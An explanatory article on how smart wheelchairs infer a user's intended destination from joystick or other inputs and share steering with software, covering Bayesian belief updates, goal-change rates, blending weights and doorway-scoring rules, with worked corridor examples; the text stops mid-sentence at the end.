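# Smart wheelchairs when the user and the software disagree about the destination

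## How a smart wheelchair guesses a destination and shares the steering

The user of a powered wheelchair steers its motorized wheels with a joystick or some other control. A smart wheelchair adds sensors and a computer that can change how the motors respond to the user's commands. The computer may slow the chair in front of a wall, line it up with a doorway or drive it to another room. Some smart wheelchairs also use the steering to estimate where the user wants to go, which is called intent inference, and then add steering of their own toward that place. A correct estimate saves the user a lot of work. If the estimate is wrong, the chair heads somewhere the user does not want to go, and the user has to correct its course with the same control that was already too tiring or too coarse.

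### Who drives powered wheelchairs, and with what

Clinicians prescribe powered wheelchairs for people with impaired arms or trunk, including people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), according to *Wheelchair and power mobility*, a reference text from the American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation (AAPM&R). In *A survey of user perspectives on control devices for electrically powered wheelchairs*, Dolan and Henderson (2016) surveyed 262 adults in south-east Scotland whose chairs came from the National Health Service. Multiple sclerosis was the most common diagnosis (28.3%), ahead of cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury. On average, respondents used their chairs 6.7 days a week and 9.2 hours a day. A hand joystick was used by 94.6% of them, switches by 2.7%, a chin joystick by 2.3% and a foot control by one person. Nobody used sip-and-puff, a tube through which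 the user steers by breathing in and out.

Alternative interfaces, meaning any control other than a hand joystick, are rare. They send less information than a joystick, and the people who use them often have the greatest need of assistance. Loke, Goh and colleagues, in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, fitted one research chair with three kinds of control. The proportional joystick worked in every direction and gave a stronger response to a harder push. The head array, a set of headrest pads that the user taps with the head, commanded one kind of motion at a time unless the user could press two pads together. The sip-and-puff tube offered four fixed commands with no gradations. Sip-and-puff users often drive with a latch, which keeps the chair rolling forward while each breath only turns it.

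Most of the Scottish respondents were content with their controls, and hand-joystick users rated their overall satisfaction 4.2 out of 5. But 42.4% of those who answered the question said that fatigue limited their use of the chair, and 28.0% of respondents reported an accident or mishap. The survey also reached only people who already had a chair. Loke and colleagues point out that visual, motor or cognitive impairments keep some people from driving one safely, and much of the research on smart wheelchairs aims to help those people.

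### What the software adds

In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a typical research machine on a commercial powered wheelchair. They added a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), a stereo camera, a motion sensor and encoders that count wheel turns. The software uses data from these sensors to build a map, locate the chair on it and plan a path.

How much of the driving the software then takes over is a choice. Argall, in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, describes a continuum from full manual control to full automation. In many smart wheelchairs, which fall between the two, the user picks the goal and the route while the software handles the fine motion and the obstacles. Argall also reports that users of assistive devices overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible. One of the two works cited for that claim is a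 survey of artificial arms, so the evidence for wheelchair users is weaker than the claim suggests.

Products on sale mostly help with obstacles. Loke and colleagues count two that work without changes to the building, the Smile Smart System and LUCI, an accessory that adds sensors around an existing chair. More have appeared in 2026. Pride Mobility (2026) advertises a chair with LiDAR assistance for narrow doorways, but this is a maker's claim without published tests. TechRadar's *I rode in a self-driving powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles and people* (2026) describes a short trade-fair ride in the Strutt ev1c, which drives itself to places the user has saved and selects by touchscreen, app or voice. None of these accounts mentions a chair that works out an unstated destination from the steering, and the evidence on that comes from research machines.

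Shared driving can help when the software already knows the destination. Xu and colleagues had 21 people without impairments drive through a corridor about 25 m long, past eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. The participants collided 27 times in all when they steered alone and 18 times when they shared the steering with the software. The software driving alone collided 158 times. With sharing, the average time also fell from 92.1 to 72.5 seconds, and joystick use fell from 61.2% to 14.0%. Every participant drove in the same order, manual first and shared last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The participants had also selected the end point on a screen beforehand, so the software did not have to guess it, and the study did not test what happens when it guesses wrong.

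### One control cycle

The following example, which later sections also use, is invented, and no one measured its numbers on a chair. A user drives along a corridor that has door A on the left and door B on the right. The chair moves at 0.5 metres per second, which is a little fast for a crowded corridor. Participants in a study by Xu and colleagues averaged about 0.35 metres per second on their shared-control runs. The software takes one input from the control every 0.3 seconds, the sampling period in a 2013 wheelchair study by Hüntemann and colleagues, so the chair covers 15 centimetres between inputs.

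*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, divides shared control into estimating the user's intent, planning, and blending the user's command with the software's. A full cycle has five steps, because the system must first read the user's control and finally drive the motors.

The software first converts a push on the joystick into two numbers, a forward speed and a turning rate. The example uses only the direction of the input, which can point to A, to B or to neither.

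Next it updates the belief. The software holds a list of candidate goals, the places it treats as possible destinations, and the belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to them at that moment. To revise the belief it needs a user model, which gives the probability that a user with a given goal would produce a given input. The corridor has two candidate goals and this user model:

| | Input points to A | Input points to B | Input points to neither |
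|---|---|---|---|
| User wants A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| User wants B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The model allows for slips by assuming that a user who wants door A will, on average, make six inputs out of ten toward A, two toward B and two toward neither. An input toward A is three times as probable from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B, so Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, triples the odds of A over B. An input toward neither door is equally probable in both cases and leaves the odds unchanged.

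The numbers in such a table are assumptions about the user. Loke and colleagues avoid intent inference altogether because assumptions about a user's goals and consistency of control may not hold from one task, day or interface to the next. A table that fits someone with a steady hand on a joystick may fit the same person badly after nine hours in the chair, and it may not fit a sip-and-puff user at all.

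Next, in the planning step, the software computes the command that would move the chair toward the favoured candidate, for instance forward at 0.5 metres per second while turning right toward B.

A rule called arbitration then combines the user's command and the software's command into a single motion, either by switching between them or by mixing them. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, too little automation at this point leaves the user with a heavy workload, and too much can erode the user's sense of control.

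Last, the motors carry out the result, the chair moves, and 0.3 seconds after the previous input the cycle starts again.

### The weight in the blend

Blending is arbitration by weighted average:

u = (1 − b)·u_user + b·u_software

Here u_user is the user's command, u_software is the software's, and u is the command sent to the motors. The weight b, between 0 and 1, sets the software's share. At b = 0 the chair does exactly what the user asks, and at b = 1 the user's input has no direct effect on the motion.

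Suppose the user in the corridor wants A and commands a left turn of 20 degrees per second, while the software, which rates B as more likely, commands a right turn at the same rate. If b, the software's share of the steering, is 0.25, the chair turns left at 10 degrees per second. At 0.5 the two commands cancel and the chair goes straight. At 0.75 it turns right at 10 degrees per second, even though the user is holding the joystick to the left. The value of b at which the chair starts to turn the wrong way depends on how fast a turn each one commands. If a weak hand limits the user to 10 degrees per second against the software's 20, the chair turns right once b exceeds one third, rather than one half.

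Designers don't have to fix b in advance. Argall describes earlier work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa on assistive teleoperation (a person steering a robot with software help) in which the software's share of control grows with its confidence in the inferred goal. This is sensible when the inference is right, because the software helps most when it has good reason to. But when the software is confident and wrong, the user has the least control.

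Xu and colleagues mix paths instead of commands. They average the path implied by the joystick with the path from the planner, and they put their weight on the user, the reverse of b. The weight depends on how many joystick signals arrive within a time window, so the user's activity sets the balance and the software's confidence plays no part. (The paper prints the weight as 1 − e^k, which is negative for any positive count k. The exponent has presumably lost a minus sign, because the weight should lie between 0 and 1.)

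### Goal conflict and collision veto

The user and the chair are in goal conflict when the chair is assisting toward a place the user does not want to go. A chair can also depart from the user's command because of a collision veto. LUCI, for example, divides the surroundings into eight zones and, ten times a second, limits forward speed and turning rate for each zone according to the obstacles and drop-offs its sensors detect. It reduces any command above a limit to that limit before it reaches the motors. This veto uses no candidate goals or belief about them, so it acts the same way whatever the user's destination.

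A user can find it hard to tell a goal conflict from a veto. Suppose the user in the corridor pushes left toward door A and the chair does not turn left. The software may have settled on door B as the destination, or a sensor may have detected a trolley beside door A. In a goal conflict, the user should keep pushing left, because each input is fresh evidence for A. More pushing won't overcome a veto, so the user has to go round the obstacle, wait for it to move or, on a LUCI chair, press the override button.

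On a chair that has both functions, a veto can even cause a goal conflict. If the user steers right to get round the trolley, the chair receives a run of inputs toward B, and each one counts threefold in favour of the wrong door.

In a study by Loke and colleagues with only four participants, a 29-year-old man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing drove with LUCI and then with LUCI plus REACT, an algorithm that redirects the chair toward a nearby safe heading when an obstacle blocks the way. He rated his own driving performance and confidence highest with REACT, but his rating for how often he would do such tasks at home fell from 41.3 to 34.7 out of 100. The researchers suggest that unexpected changes of heading, together with his poor sight, disoriented him, and he later preferred a setting with less redirection. A tablet on the chair showed the direction of each intervention,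 but a driver with impaired vision may get little information from a screen.

Users don't always mind being overruled. With assistance, two of the four participants needed fewer separate joystick or breath inputs in most kinds of task, even though the chair departed further from their commands. A difference between command and motion also doesn't prove a conflict. Loke and colleagues recorded an average difference of about 6 degrees in heading with the assistance switched off, caused by the chair's own hardware and software. Their measure of disagreement, the gap between the user's command and the modified one, would also be the same whether the software was steering around a trolley or had guessed the wrong door.

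### Where goal conflicts come from

The software may misread an input. Sip-and-puff controls sort breaths into commands by pressure thresholds, so a puff slightly too weak can register as the wrong command. A sip-and-puff driver in the study by Loke and colleagues listed the position of the tube and a blocked filter among his everyday difficulties. The software can also read an input correctly and still infer the wrong destination. To enter a narrow doorway on the left, a driver may first swing out to the right for room to turn. The user model in the corridor counts that swing as three-to-one evidence for door B.

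The user may also change their mind. Someone heading toward A remembers an appointment at B and turns the joystick. The software interpreted the earlier inputs correctly, but they no longer reflect where the user wants to go.

Another problem arises when the user's destination is not among the candidate goals. In a simulated test of blended steering, Argall's laboratory took the navigation goal from a program that detected doorways. A chair that relies on such a program has no matching goal for a user who wants to stop at a noticeboard between two doors. In the corridor example, the probabilities of A and B must add up to 1 even when the user wants neither. The Strutt chair also drives itself only to saved places, but its user picks the destination from a list and can see when it is missing.

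The remaining source is input the user did not intend. Of the 250 people who answered Dolan and Henderson's question about limits on use, 23 named tremor in the hand or arm. Ten hand-joystick users complained of accidental activation, such as a sleeve catching the speed control, a passer-by nudging the stick or a carer bumping the switch. Not all of these would steer the chair, and the survey asked about controls rather than intent inference, so it doesn't measure how often goal conflicts occur. It does show that stray input is an ordinary part of using a powered wheelchair. The corridor's user model allows for stray input but treats each slip as independent of the one before. If a sleeve holds the joystick to the right for three seconds, the software receives ten inputs toward B and counts each as separate evidence.

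## Why the chair keeps steering toward the old goal

Each input slightly changes the software's belief about the destination, and the next input updates that changed belief. Engineers call this recursive Bayesian estimation. It protects a driver whose hand slips, because one stray push has little effect after a long run of steady ones. But when a driver changes their mind, the earlier pushes still favor the old goal. How long the chair holds to that goal depends largely on the assumed probability that a user changes goals between one input and the next.

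### The Leuven framework

A group at KU Leuven in Belgium developed the method for wheelchairs. Because ordinary wheelchair controls cannot specify exactly which manoeuvre the driver intends, Demeester (2007), in *User-Adapted Plan Recognition and Shared Control for Wheelchair Driver Assistance under Uncertainty*, represented each possible plan as a whole trajectory from the chair's present position to a goal. This helps when a driver swings right to get through a narrow door on the left. If the software includes that swing in a path to the door, it can count a push to the right as evidence that the driver is heading there.

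Demeester, Hüntemann and colleagues (2008), in *User-adapted plan recognition and user-adapted shared control*, presented the approach as a general framework and tested it in simulation and on Sharioto, the group's robotic wheelchair. A year later Demeester, Hüntemann and colleagues (2009), in *Augmenting information from Brain-Computer Interfaces through Bayesian plan recognition*, applied it to brain signals and set out the calculation. With a memory of one step, it comes to this:

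new belief in g = η · P(input | g) · Σ P(g | g′) · old belief in g′

The sum runs over all the candidate goals g′, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The software computes the sum before it uses the new input, a step called the time update. P(g | g′), which the Leuven papers call the plan process model, is the probability that a user who wanted g′ a moment ago wants g now. In the next step, the measurement update, the software multiplies the sum by P(input | g), the user model.

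In the 2009 application, the time update moved no probability from one goal to another, so the software in effect assumed that the user never changed goal. It stored 24 fixed goal positions and treated each plan as a straight line to one of them. Whenever the chair moved, the software drew a new line from the chair's new position to each goal and gave it the full probability of the old line to that goal.

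In the test, a person wearing a cap with 64 electrodes drove a simulated wheelchair by brain signals, which a classifier sorted twice a second into left, forward or right. The simulator picked a goal at random, showed it to the driver and picked another once the chair came within half a metre. Demeester and colleagues report that the software estimated the goal rather well when the chair was near it. From farther away, it gave a high probability to either the true goal or some of its neighbours. They show sample runs but give no error rate. The driver had full control throughout and never had to abandon a goal halfway, so the test could not show how the software handles a change of mind.

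The 2009 version also accounts for the chance that the software misread the input. It keeps the classifier's probabilities for all three commands, rather than settling on the most likely one, and uses them to average the beliefs that each command would produce. In the corridor example, with the two doors equally likely, an input that is certainly toward A raises the belief in A from 50% to 75%. If the classifier gives 50% to an input toward A, 30% to one toward B and 20% to neither, the belief rises only to 55%.

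### A user model for one driver

Buildings rarely come with a fixed list of goal positions, so a later Leuven thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Navigation*, has the software choose among local trajectories, which are short paths that fan out from the chair. Without fixed destinations to link new paths to previous ones, the software needs another way to carry forward its belief about what the user wants. It compares the path the chair drove with the paths the user might have had in mind, and uses the distance between them as evidence.

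The thesis also fits the user model to the individual, using Gaussian process regression on recorded pairs of driving situation and steering input. This statistical method learns a smooth relation from examples and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions at each point.

In a 2013 study, Hüntemann and colleagues fitted a personal model to nine minutes of driving by a person with spastic quadriplegia, a condition in which stiff muscles impair all four limbs. They then tested it on five more minutes of that person's driving, with 144 local plans as the candidates. At the study's sampling period of 0.3 seconds, nine minutes gives about 1,800 inputs, which is a lot of data about how one hand moves a joystick, but all from a single driver. The researchers warned that the posterior (the belief after the measurement update) could be overconfident and occasionally wrong.

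Software can easily become overconfident by counting one long push as many separate pieces of evidence, as it does in the corridor when a sleeve catches the joystick.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. In *User-specific Gaussian Process Model of Wheelchair Drivers with a Haptic Joystick Interface*, Hüntemann, Demeester and Vander Poorten (2018) evaluated such a model 40 times a second on a graphics processor, although the assistance needed only five evaluations a second. They illustrated the model by using it to recognise the plans of a driver with spasticity.

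### Thirteen inputs

Suppose the user in the corridor starts with both doors equally likely and makes twelve inputs toward A. Each input triples the odds of A, bringing them to 3¹², or 531,441 to 1. The user then remembers an appointment at B and turns the joystick to the right. Each input toward B divides those odds by three, so the doors are equally likely again after twelve inputs, and the thirteenth makes B more likely. At 0.3 seconds per input, that takes 3.9 seconds, during which the chair covers 1.95 metres. These numbers, like all the corridor figures, are illustrative.

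The calculation is correct if the user has only one goal. A person who wants A will sometimes push toward B by mistake. If the software rules out a change of mind, a push toward B must be either a mistake or a sign that the person wanted B from the start, and it takes many pushes to make the second explanation more likely.

This resistance to new evidence is called belief inertia, and in this form it has no upper limit. The user has to make one more input toward the new goal than they made toward the old one. After 60 inputs toward A, which take 18 seconds, the user needs 61 toward B. In that time the chair would travel more than nine metres and may well reach door A. Treating each input as stronger evidence doesn't help, because that strengthens the earlier inputs by the same factor.

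The chair's motion also depends on arbitration, so the belief alone doesn't determine when the chair turns. But where the software's share of the steering grows with its confidence, the two delays add up. Jain and Argall's *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* gives a rule of this kind for a robot arm, in which confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two leading goals. The software has no share until confidence passes 30%, and it has its maximum share of 70% when confidence is above 90%.

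Under that rule, the software in the corridor would keep its maximum share of control through the first nine inputs toward B, because the odds still favor A by 27 to 1 after the ninth. If the user steers right and the software steers left, each at 20 degrees per second, the chair keeps turning left at 8 degrees per second for 2.7 seconds.

### Letting the goal change

Jain and Argall's time update allows the user to change goal with probability Δ at each step. Each goal keeps 1 − Δ of its probability, and the other goals share the rest equally. With Δ = 0, the user pursues one goal throughout, as in the 2009 wheelchair simulation. With two goals and Δ = 0.5, earlier inputs have no effect on the estimate, because the update makes both doors equally likely before each new input.

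If the corridor software uses Δ = 0.01, it moves 1% of A's probability to B and 1% of B's to A before each new input. This hardly matters while the two probabilities are close, but when A is at 99.5%, it roughly triples B's probability, from 0.5% to 1.5%. The odds for A fall from 198 to 66, and the next input toward A only brings them back to 198, so they never exceed 198 however long the user drives toward A.

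If each input multiplies the odds by L, the limit is about (L − 1)(1 − Δ)/Δ, which for L = 3 gives 198.

When the user now turns toward B, the odds for A fall to 22, then to 6, then to 1.9, and the fourth input puts B ahead by 1.6 to 1. That takes 1.2 seconds and 0.6 metres. It makes no difference whether the user had made twelve inputs toward A or 60. The same calculation for other rates, again after twelve inputs toward A, gives these figures:

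| Chance of a changed goal at each input | Average time between changes | Highest odds for A | Inputs toward B before B leads | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | no limit | 13 | 3.9 s | 1.95 m |
| 0.05% | 10 minutes | about 4,000 to 1 | 7 | 2.1 s | 1.05 m |
| 1% | 30 seconds | 198 to 1 | 4 | 1.2 s | 0.6 m |
| 10% | 3 seconds | 18 to 1 | 2 | 0.6 s | 0.3 m |

Even a very small rate removes a good part of the delay. Raising it from zero to once in ten minutes saves six inputs, and raising it further to once in 30 seconds saves three more.

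A designer can also cap the probability that the software assigns to any goal. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, set the cap at 95% to keep their robot arm from becoming overconfident. In the corridor example, this limits the odds to 19 to 1, which three inputs toward B would reverse. Their user study compared complete systems, so it cannot show how much the cap contributed.

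Jain and Argall tested estimators with people who changed goal, though on a robot arm. Twelve able-bodied novices steered the arm with a joystick through four tasks. In one extra trial of each task, they switched goal partway and pressed a button to mark the moment. The researchers compared four estimators, including a memory-based method that uses the whole path so far and has no term for a changed goal. Their own estimator used Δ = 0.1 and combined the arm's distance from each goal with the direction of the user's input.

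When users kept one goal, the memory-based method identified it earliest. When they switched goals, it was often wrong while assigning a high probability to its answer. In the switching trials, the estimator with the change term did significantly better on a score that penalises confident errors, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the share of time they were right. The gain came from being less confident when wrong, which the driver feels on a chair that gives the software more control when it is more confident.

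The change term also had a drawback. In trials with a goal switch, every method except the memory-based one began helping later. When Jain and Argall turned the assistance on, they used only their own two estimators, so no participant had to pull against an arm that the memory-based method was steering toward an abandoned goal.

### Choosing the rate

The most natural way to set the rate is from how often the user changes destination. If a person does so about once in ten minutes of driving, the rate for 0.3-second steps is 0.05%. None of the wheelchair studies described here measure how often users change destination. Jain and Argall set Δ to 0.1 without deriving it from data, and they leave the effect of this number as a question for future work. The thesis *Probabilistic Human-Robot Navigation* estimates its model's parameters from data, which could in principle supply a rate. But at one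 change every ten minutes, a nine-minute recording would contain only about one change, which is too few to estimate a rate well.

The assumed rate of goal changes also depends on the time between inputs. A 1% chance of a change per input means one change every 30 seconds on average if inputs arrive every 0.3 seconds, but one every 20 seconds if they arrive every 0.2 seconds. If a designer shortens the interval without lowering the 1%, the software will assume that the user changes goals more often.

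A designer may still want a rate above the true one, because the limit on the odds also reduces the damage from other errors, such as counting one long push many times or relying on a wrong user model. A rate of 1% would then be a reasonable safety margin, even though it overstates the person's true rate.

### What a higher rate costs a driver with tremor

Software that responds quickly to a new goal responds just as quickly to inputs the user did not intend, a problem *Robot Trajectron V2* calls the action-noise dilemma. If the software filters out unexpected commands, it may suppress a real change of goal, but if it follows every command, it passes unintended ones on to the motors.

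In the sleeve example, the user has made twelve inputs toward A when the sleeve holds the joystick to the right for three seconds, producing ten inputs toward B. With a rate of zero, the odds for A drop to 9 to 1, so the software still favours the correct door. With a rate of 1%, B moves ahead on the fourth of these ten inputs and leads by about 170 to 1 after the tenth. Once the sleeve comes free, the user has to make four inputs toward A to put A ahead again.

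Ordinary slips do the same on a smaller scale. In the corridor's user model, two inputs in ten go toward the wrong door, and the software takes 200 inputs a minute. If the slips are independent, two in a row occur about six times a minute and four in a row about once every four minutes. At a rate of 10%, any two in a row reverse the belief, and at 1%, any four do. These counts are minimums, since a mixture of slips and other inputs can also reverse it. A spasm that lasts a second or more produces wrong inputs one after another, so a real driver could fare much worse.

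Fitting the user model to such a driver helps with the slips but brings back some of the delay. Suppose that out of 100 inputs the driver makes 45 toward the door they want, 35 toward the other and 20 toward neither. Each input toward a door then favours that door by only about 1.3 to 1. With the 1% rate, and after twelve inputs toward A, the driver has to make nine in a row toward B before B leads, compared with four for a driver with a steady hand. Nine inputs take 2.7 seconds and 1.35 metres. Fewer than half of this driver's inputs go toward the door they want, so nine in a row is rare and the real delay is longer. Each input gives the software less information about this driver's goal, and no choice of rate makes up for that.

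Averaging the inputs over time has the same trade-off. Jain and Argall average over two seconds, and Fu and colleagues over one. If a driver goes from full left to full right, a two-second average still points left for the first second, during which the chair travels half a metre at the corridor speed.

The user model in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) mixes two measures, with a weight between 0 and 1 that adjusts how quickly it responds to a change of goal. One measure compares the direction of the user's command with that of the robot's. It responds quickly but is sensitive to noise. The other is smooth but slow to reflect a change of goal. Whatever the weight, the old belief about the goal carries over in full from one step to the next because the update has no term for a changed goal.

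### When the user model is wrong

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses a single number, β, to set how strongly each input counts as evidence of the user's goal. The probability of an input grows as exp(β · similarity), where similarity runs from −1 for a push directly away from the goal to 1 for a push straight at it. With β at about 0.55, a push straight at A and directly away from B is three-to-one evidence for A, as in the corridor. Doubling β makes the ratio nine to one. Jain and Argall, who call the corresponding number in their model a rationality index, fitted one value to pilot data and planned to tune it for each user later.

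If the index is too high for the person, the software treats slips as deliberate choices. For the driver with 35 wrong inputs in 100, using the standard three-to-one table and a rate of 1%, four wrong inputs in a row would reverse the belief about twice a minute. If the index is too low, the belief barely changes and the chair is slow to help.

A model can also be wrong about what an input means. The Leuven thesis includes a model of a driver who cannot steer left. If that driver is in the corridor and wants door A, they can only go straight or turn right, so the software never receives an input toward A. With the standard table, only their slips to the right affect the odds, so the software's belief can only move toward B.

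With a table made for this driver, the chair would interpret the same inputs differently. The table might list 80% of their inputs as going toward neither door when they want A, and 20% when they want B. Going straight past the chance to turn right would then be four-to-one evidence for A. The thesis describes a similar demonstration, in which a user who could not steer left reached goals on the left with the chair's assistance. It also concludes that the user and the chair need two-way communication for when they disagree.

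Like fatigue, the assistance itself can make a good user model outdated, because it changes how people steer. In a computer study where participants popped bubbles, Aronson and Short found that users changed their control behaviour once the system began to help, in response to the way it now moved. A model fitted to unassisted driving may therefore no longer match how the person drives. It is unknown how far this holds for wheelchairs, because the participants were not riding in what they controlled.

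### Working out which earlier actions still count

A change rate weakens all earlier evidence equally, but when someone switches to another door in the same corridor, some of their earlier actions may fit the new goal as well as the old one. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) try to sort the earlier actions instead. They study cooking, where a person and a robot take turns and the robot guesses which of 30 recipes the person is making.

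The robot keeps several candidate lists of the person's past actions, each a guess at which ones belong to the current recipe. It adds every new action to all of the lists and checks whether any list still fits a known way to make a recipe. If none does, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes. It then looks for earlier actions that are still useful, dropping the most specialised ones first. For example, fetching yogurt is still useful if the person switches from a smoothie to a parfait.

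The robot also chooses its own actions to learn which recipe the person is making. It does the steps that many recipes share and leaves the person the steps that tell recipes apart. Ghose and colleagues illustrate this with a guide robot that leads a pedestrian through a city. The robot prefers routes through intersections where the choice of street rules out most destinations, as long as those routes also suit the most likely destination.

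The simulation covered all 870 ordered pairs of a first and a second recipe. Some simulated people never changed their minds, some switched once at random, and some switched once and made a mistake in one step out of ten. For people who switched, the new method identified the second recipe sooner than an adaptation of Jain and Argall's estimator, made fewer wrong guesses and needed fewer extra steps. For people who kept to one recipe, both methods stopped guessing wrongly around the middle of the task.

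The new method sorts the past actions and acts to make the person reveal the goal, while the Bayesian estimator only watches. Either difference may explain the new method's advantage after a switch. The test on a physical robot was a single scenario with one of the researchers as the cook. In that test, the new method detected the change quickly, while the Bayesian estimator struggled until the last step.

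The method is not yet ready for wheelchairs. It assumes a complete list of goals, separate actions that nobody repeats, and strict turn-taking in which neither side may wait, but joystick inputs repeat constantly and arrive while the chair is moving. The robot also took two to five seconds to choose each action, and at the corridor speed the chair would travel 1 to 2.5 metres in that time. The 1% change rate reverses the belief within 0.6 metres and takes almost no computation, but it doesn't identify which earlier inputs still apply.

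## Why the chair wavers between two possible goals

The settings that let a chair drop an old goal after four inputs also let it switch goals by mistake. When two destinations are about equally likely, the chair may alternate between them or head for the space in between, even if the user has wanted the same door all along.

### Flips at a near tie

The simplest way to act on a belief is to steer toward the goal that is currently most likely. Suppose the corridor software starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 for door A, perhaps because the user goes there more often. One input toward door B divides the odds by three, which puts B ahead by 2 to 1, and one input toward A then restores the original odds. A driver whose hand wobbles from side to side can therefore change the software's target every 0.3 seconds. If the software turns the chair at 20 degrees per second, each change swings the heading by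 up to 6 degrees.

How much the user feels this wavering depends on how the chair divides control between the user and the software. Jain and Argall's rule gives the software no share until its confidence, here the gap between the two goals' probabilities, passes 30%. That gap is 20 points at odds of 1.5 to 1 and 33 points at 2 to 1, so the software would barely steer. With a fixed share, the software steers as strongly when the goals are nearly tied as when it is nearly certain, so every switch between goals affects the chair's movement.

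Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026) measured this wavering on a robot arm in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*. An AI model that interprets images and text used camera views of the arm to estimate which of five instructions the operator was carrying out, such as putting a blue cube in a bin. In one sequence, its top guess changed 24 times. When the researchers applied a recursive Bayesian update that assumed a 10% chance of a changed goal at each step, the top guess changed twice. Across their test recordings, the update reduced the rate of wrong switches from 3.84% to 1.05%, while the share of correct guesses stayed at about 79%.

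The filtered guesses were overconfident, so the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 7.62% to 17.31%. Du and colleagues note that the filter can also delay the response to a real change of mind. Their user study didn't test the system without the filter, so it doesn't show how much of the flicker an operator would have felt.

### Corrections that the chair provokes

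A chair can waver even when the driver makes no slips. Suppose the user wants to go straight on for the moment, but the software rates B as slightly more likely than A and turns the chair a few degrees right, towards B. The user pushes left to straighten up, and the software counts that push as three-to-one evidence for A, which puts A ahead. The software then turns the chair left, the user pushes right, and B is ahead again. Each time, the user is sensibly correcting the software's last turn, but the software counts the correction as evidence about the destination.

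The chair wavers because its user model ignores what the chair is doing. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume that the user does not change goal or actions because of the assistance. They also mention a more general model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, which estimates during the task how readily a particular user changes goals in response to the robot. Javdani and colleagues call that model computationally intractable when positions and movements vary continuously, as they do on a wheelchair.

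No wheelchair study described here measures how often this loop occurs, but Aronson and Short's bubble-popping study suggests that assistance may change how the user steers.

### Two doors average to a wall

Software can avoid flipping between goals by averaging. It calculates a motion for each candidate goal, weights each motion by the probability of its goal, and adds them up. The combined motion changes smoothly as the probabilities change, but it may take the chair somewhere nobody would want to go.

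Suppose the corridor ends in a wall 3 metres ahead, with door A 30 degrees to the left of the chair's heading and door B 30 degrees to the right. If the doors are equally likely, the sideways parts of the motions toward them cancel, and the chair drives straight at the wall between the doors.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, worked out the general case for the method of Javdani and colleagues, which picks the motion with the best expected value over all the goals. On open floor, the assistance heads for a single point and settles there:

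target = P(A) · position of A + P(B) · position of B

The doors in the corridor are 3.46 metres apart. At odds of 3 to 1 for door A, the target is a point on the wall, 87 centimetres to the side of the middle of door A. At 27 to 1, it is still 12 centimetres off. If the doorway leaves 5 centimetres of clearance on each side of the chair, the chair won't line up until the user has made four more inputs toward A than toward B, which brings the odds to 81 to 1.

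Aiming at the middle of a doorway is harder when the software allows for the user changing their goal. If it assumes a 10% chance of a change at each input, the odds in favour of door A never get much above 18 to 1, so the chair aims 18 centimetres off the middle however long the user steers toward A. At 1%, it can aim to within 2 centimetres, but only while the user keeps steering. If the odds are 81 to 1 and the next ten inputs point to neither door, the odds fall to about 9 to 1 and the target ends up 35 centimetres off the middle. A user who rests their hand for three seconds because the chair seems to have understood would feel it drift toward the frame.

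In this analysis, the user's command changes only the belief, and so only the target. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed using only the cruise control. In their earlier study, participants learned to make such a system stop where they wanted by balancing the probabilities, so an evenly split belief may be deliberate. The analysis itself involved no users.

Blending the user's command with the software's also averages the two, so it has the same weakness. If they are steering around opposite sides of a pillar, each path is safe but the average hits the pillar. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) proves that linear blending is suboptimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues made the same safety argument for wheelchairs and tried a probabilistic alternative, but only in simulation.

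Belief-weighted motion remains common in research on robot arms. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, the robot's command is the sum of the actions for all the goals, each multiplied by its probability. Averaging does less harm there because an arm above an open desk can head between two objects for a while without hitting anything, whereas a chair heading between two doors soon hits the wall.

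### A wheelchair that scores doorways

*Human-Wheelchair Collaboration Through Prediction of Intention and Adaptive Assistance* (Carlson and Demiris, 2008) describes a chair that picks one goal and never averages between goals. The driver started in an office and could go through either of two doorways or stay in the room. *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* (Carlson and Demiris, 2012) extends the system to three doorways and adds obstacle avoidance.

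The software gives each doorway a score between 0 and 1:

C = e^(−d) · e^(−2θ/180)

Here d is the distance to the doorway and θ is the angle in degrees between the chair's heading and the doorway. If no doorway scores above 0.2, the software gives no help and the joystick drives the motors. Otherwise, the software picks the doorway with the highest score. The researchers chose 0.2 by experiment, as a compromise between missing real targets and pulling the chair toward false ones.

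This threshold prevents most wavering between doors. With distances in metres, a doorway 30 degrees off the chair's heading passes the 0.2 threshold only within about 1.3 metres. Two doorways, one 30 degrees to the left and one 30 degrees to the right, could therefore both qualify only if they were no more than about 1.3 metres apart. Desks, which Carlson and Demiris also mention as possible targets, can easily be that close together. If two such targets tie, the rule does not favour the one already chosen, so the slightest turn can change which one the chair selects.

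A joystick push affects the score only by moving the chair, and because the chair takes about two seconds to reach full speed, a brief slip hardly matters. The software's own steering also affects the score. When the chair is 1.2 metres from a doorway and facing 30 degrees away from it, the score is 0.22. If the software then turns the chair to face the doorway, the score rises to 0.30, although the user has given no new sign of where they want to go. The software's steering makes it more confident in its guess, which tends to keep the chair heading for the same place even when the guess is wrong. This follows from the formula, but neither study tests it.

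Once a doorway has won, the 2012 version plans a path through it and blends as follows:

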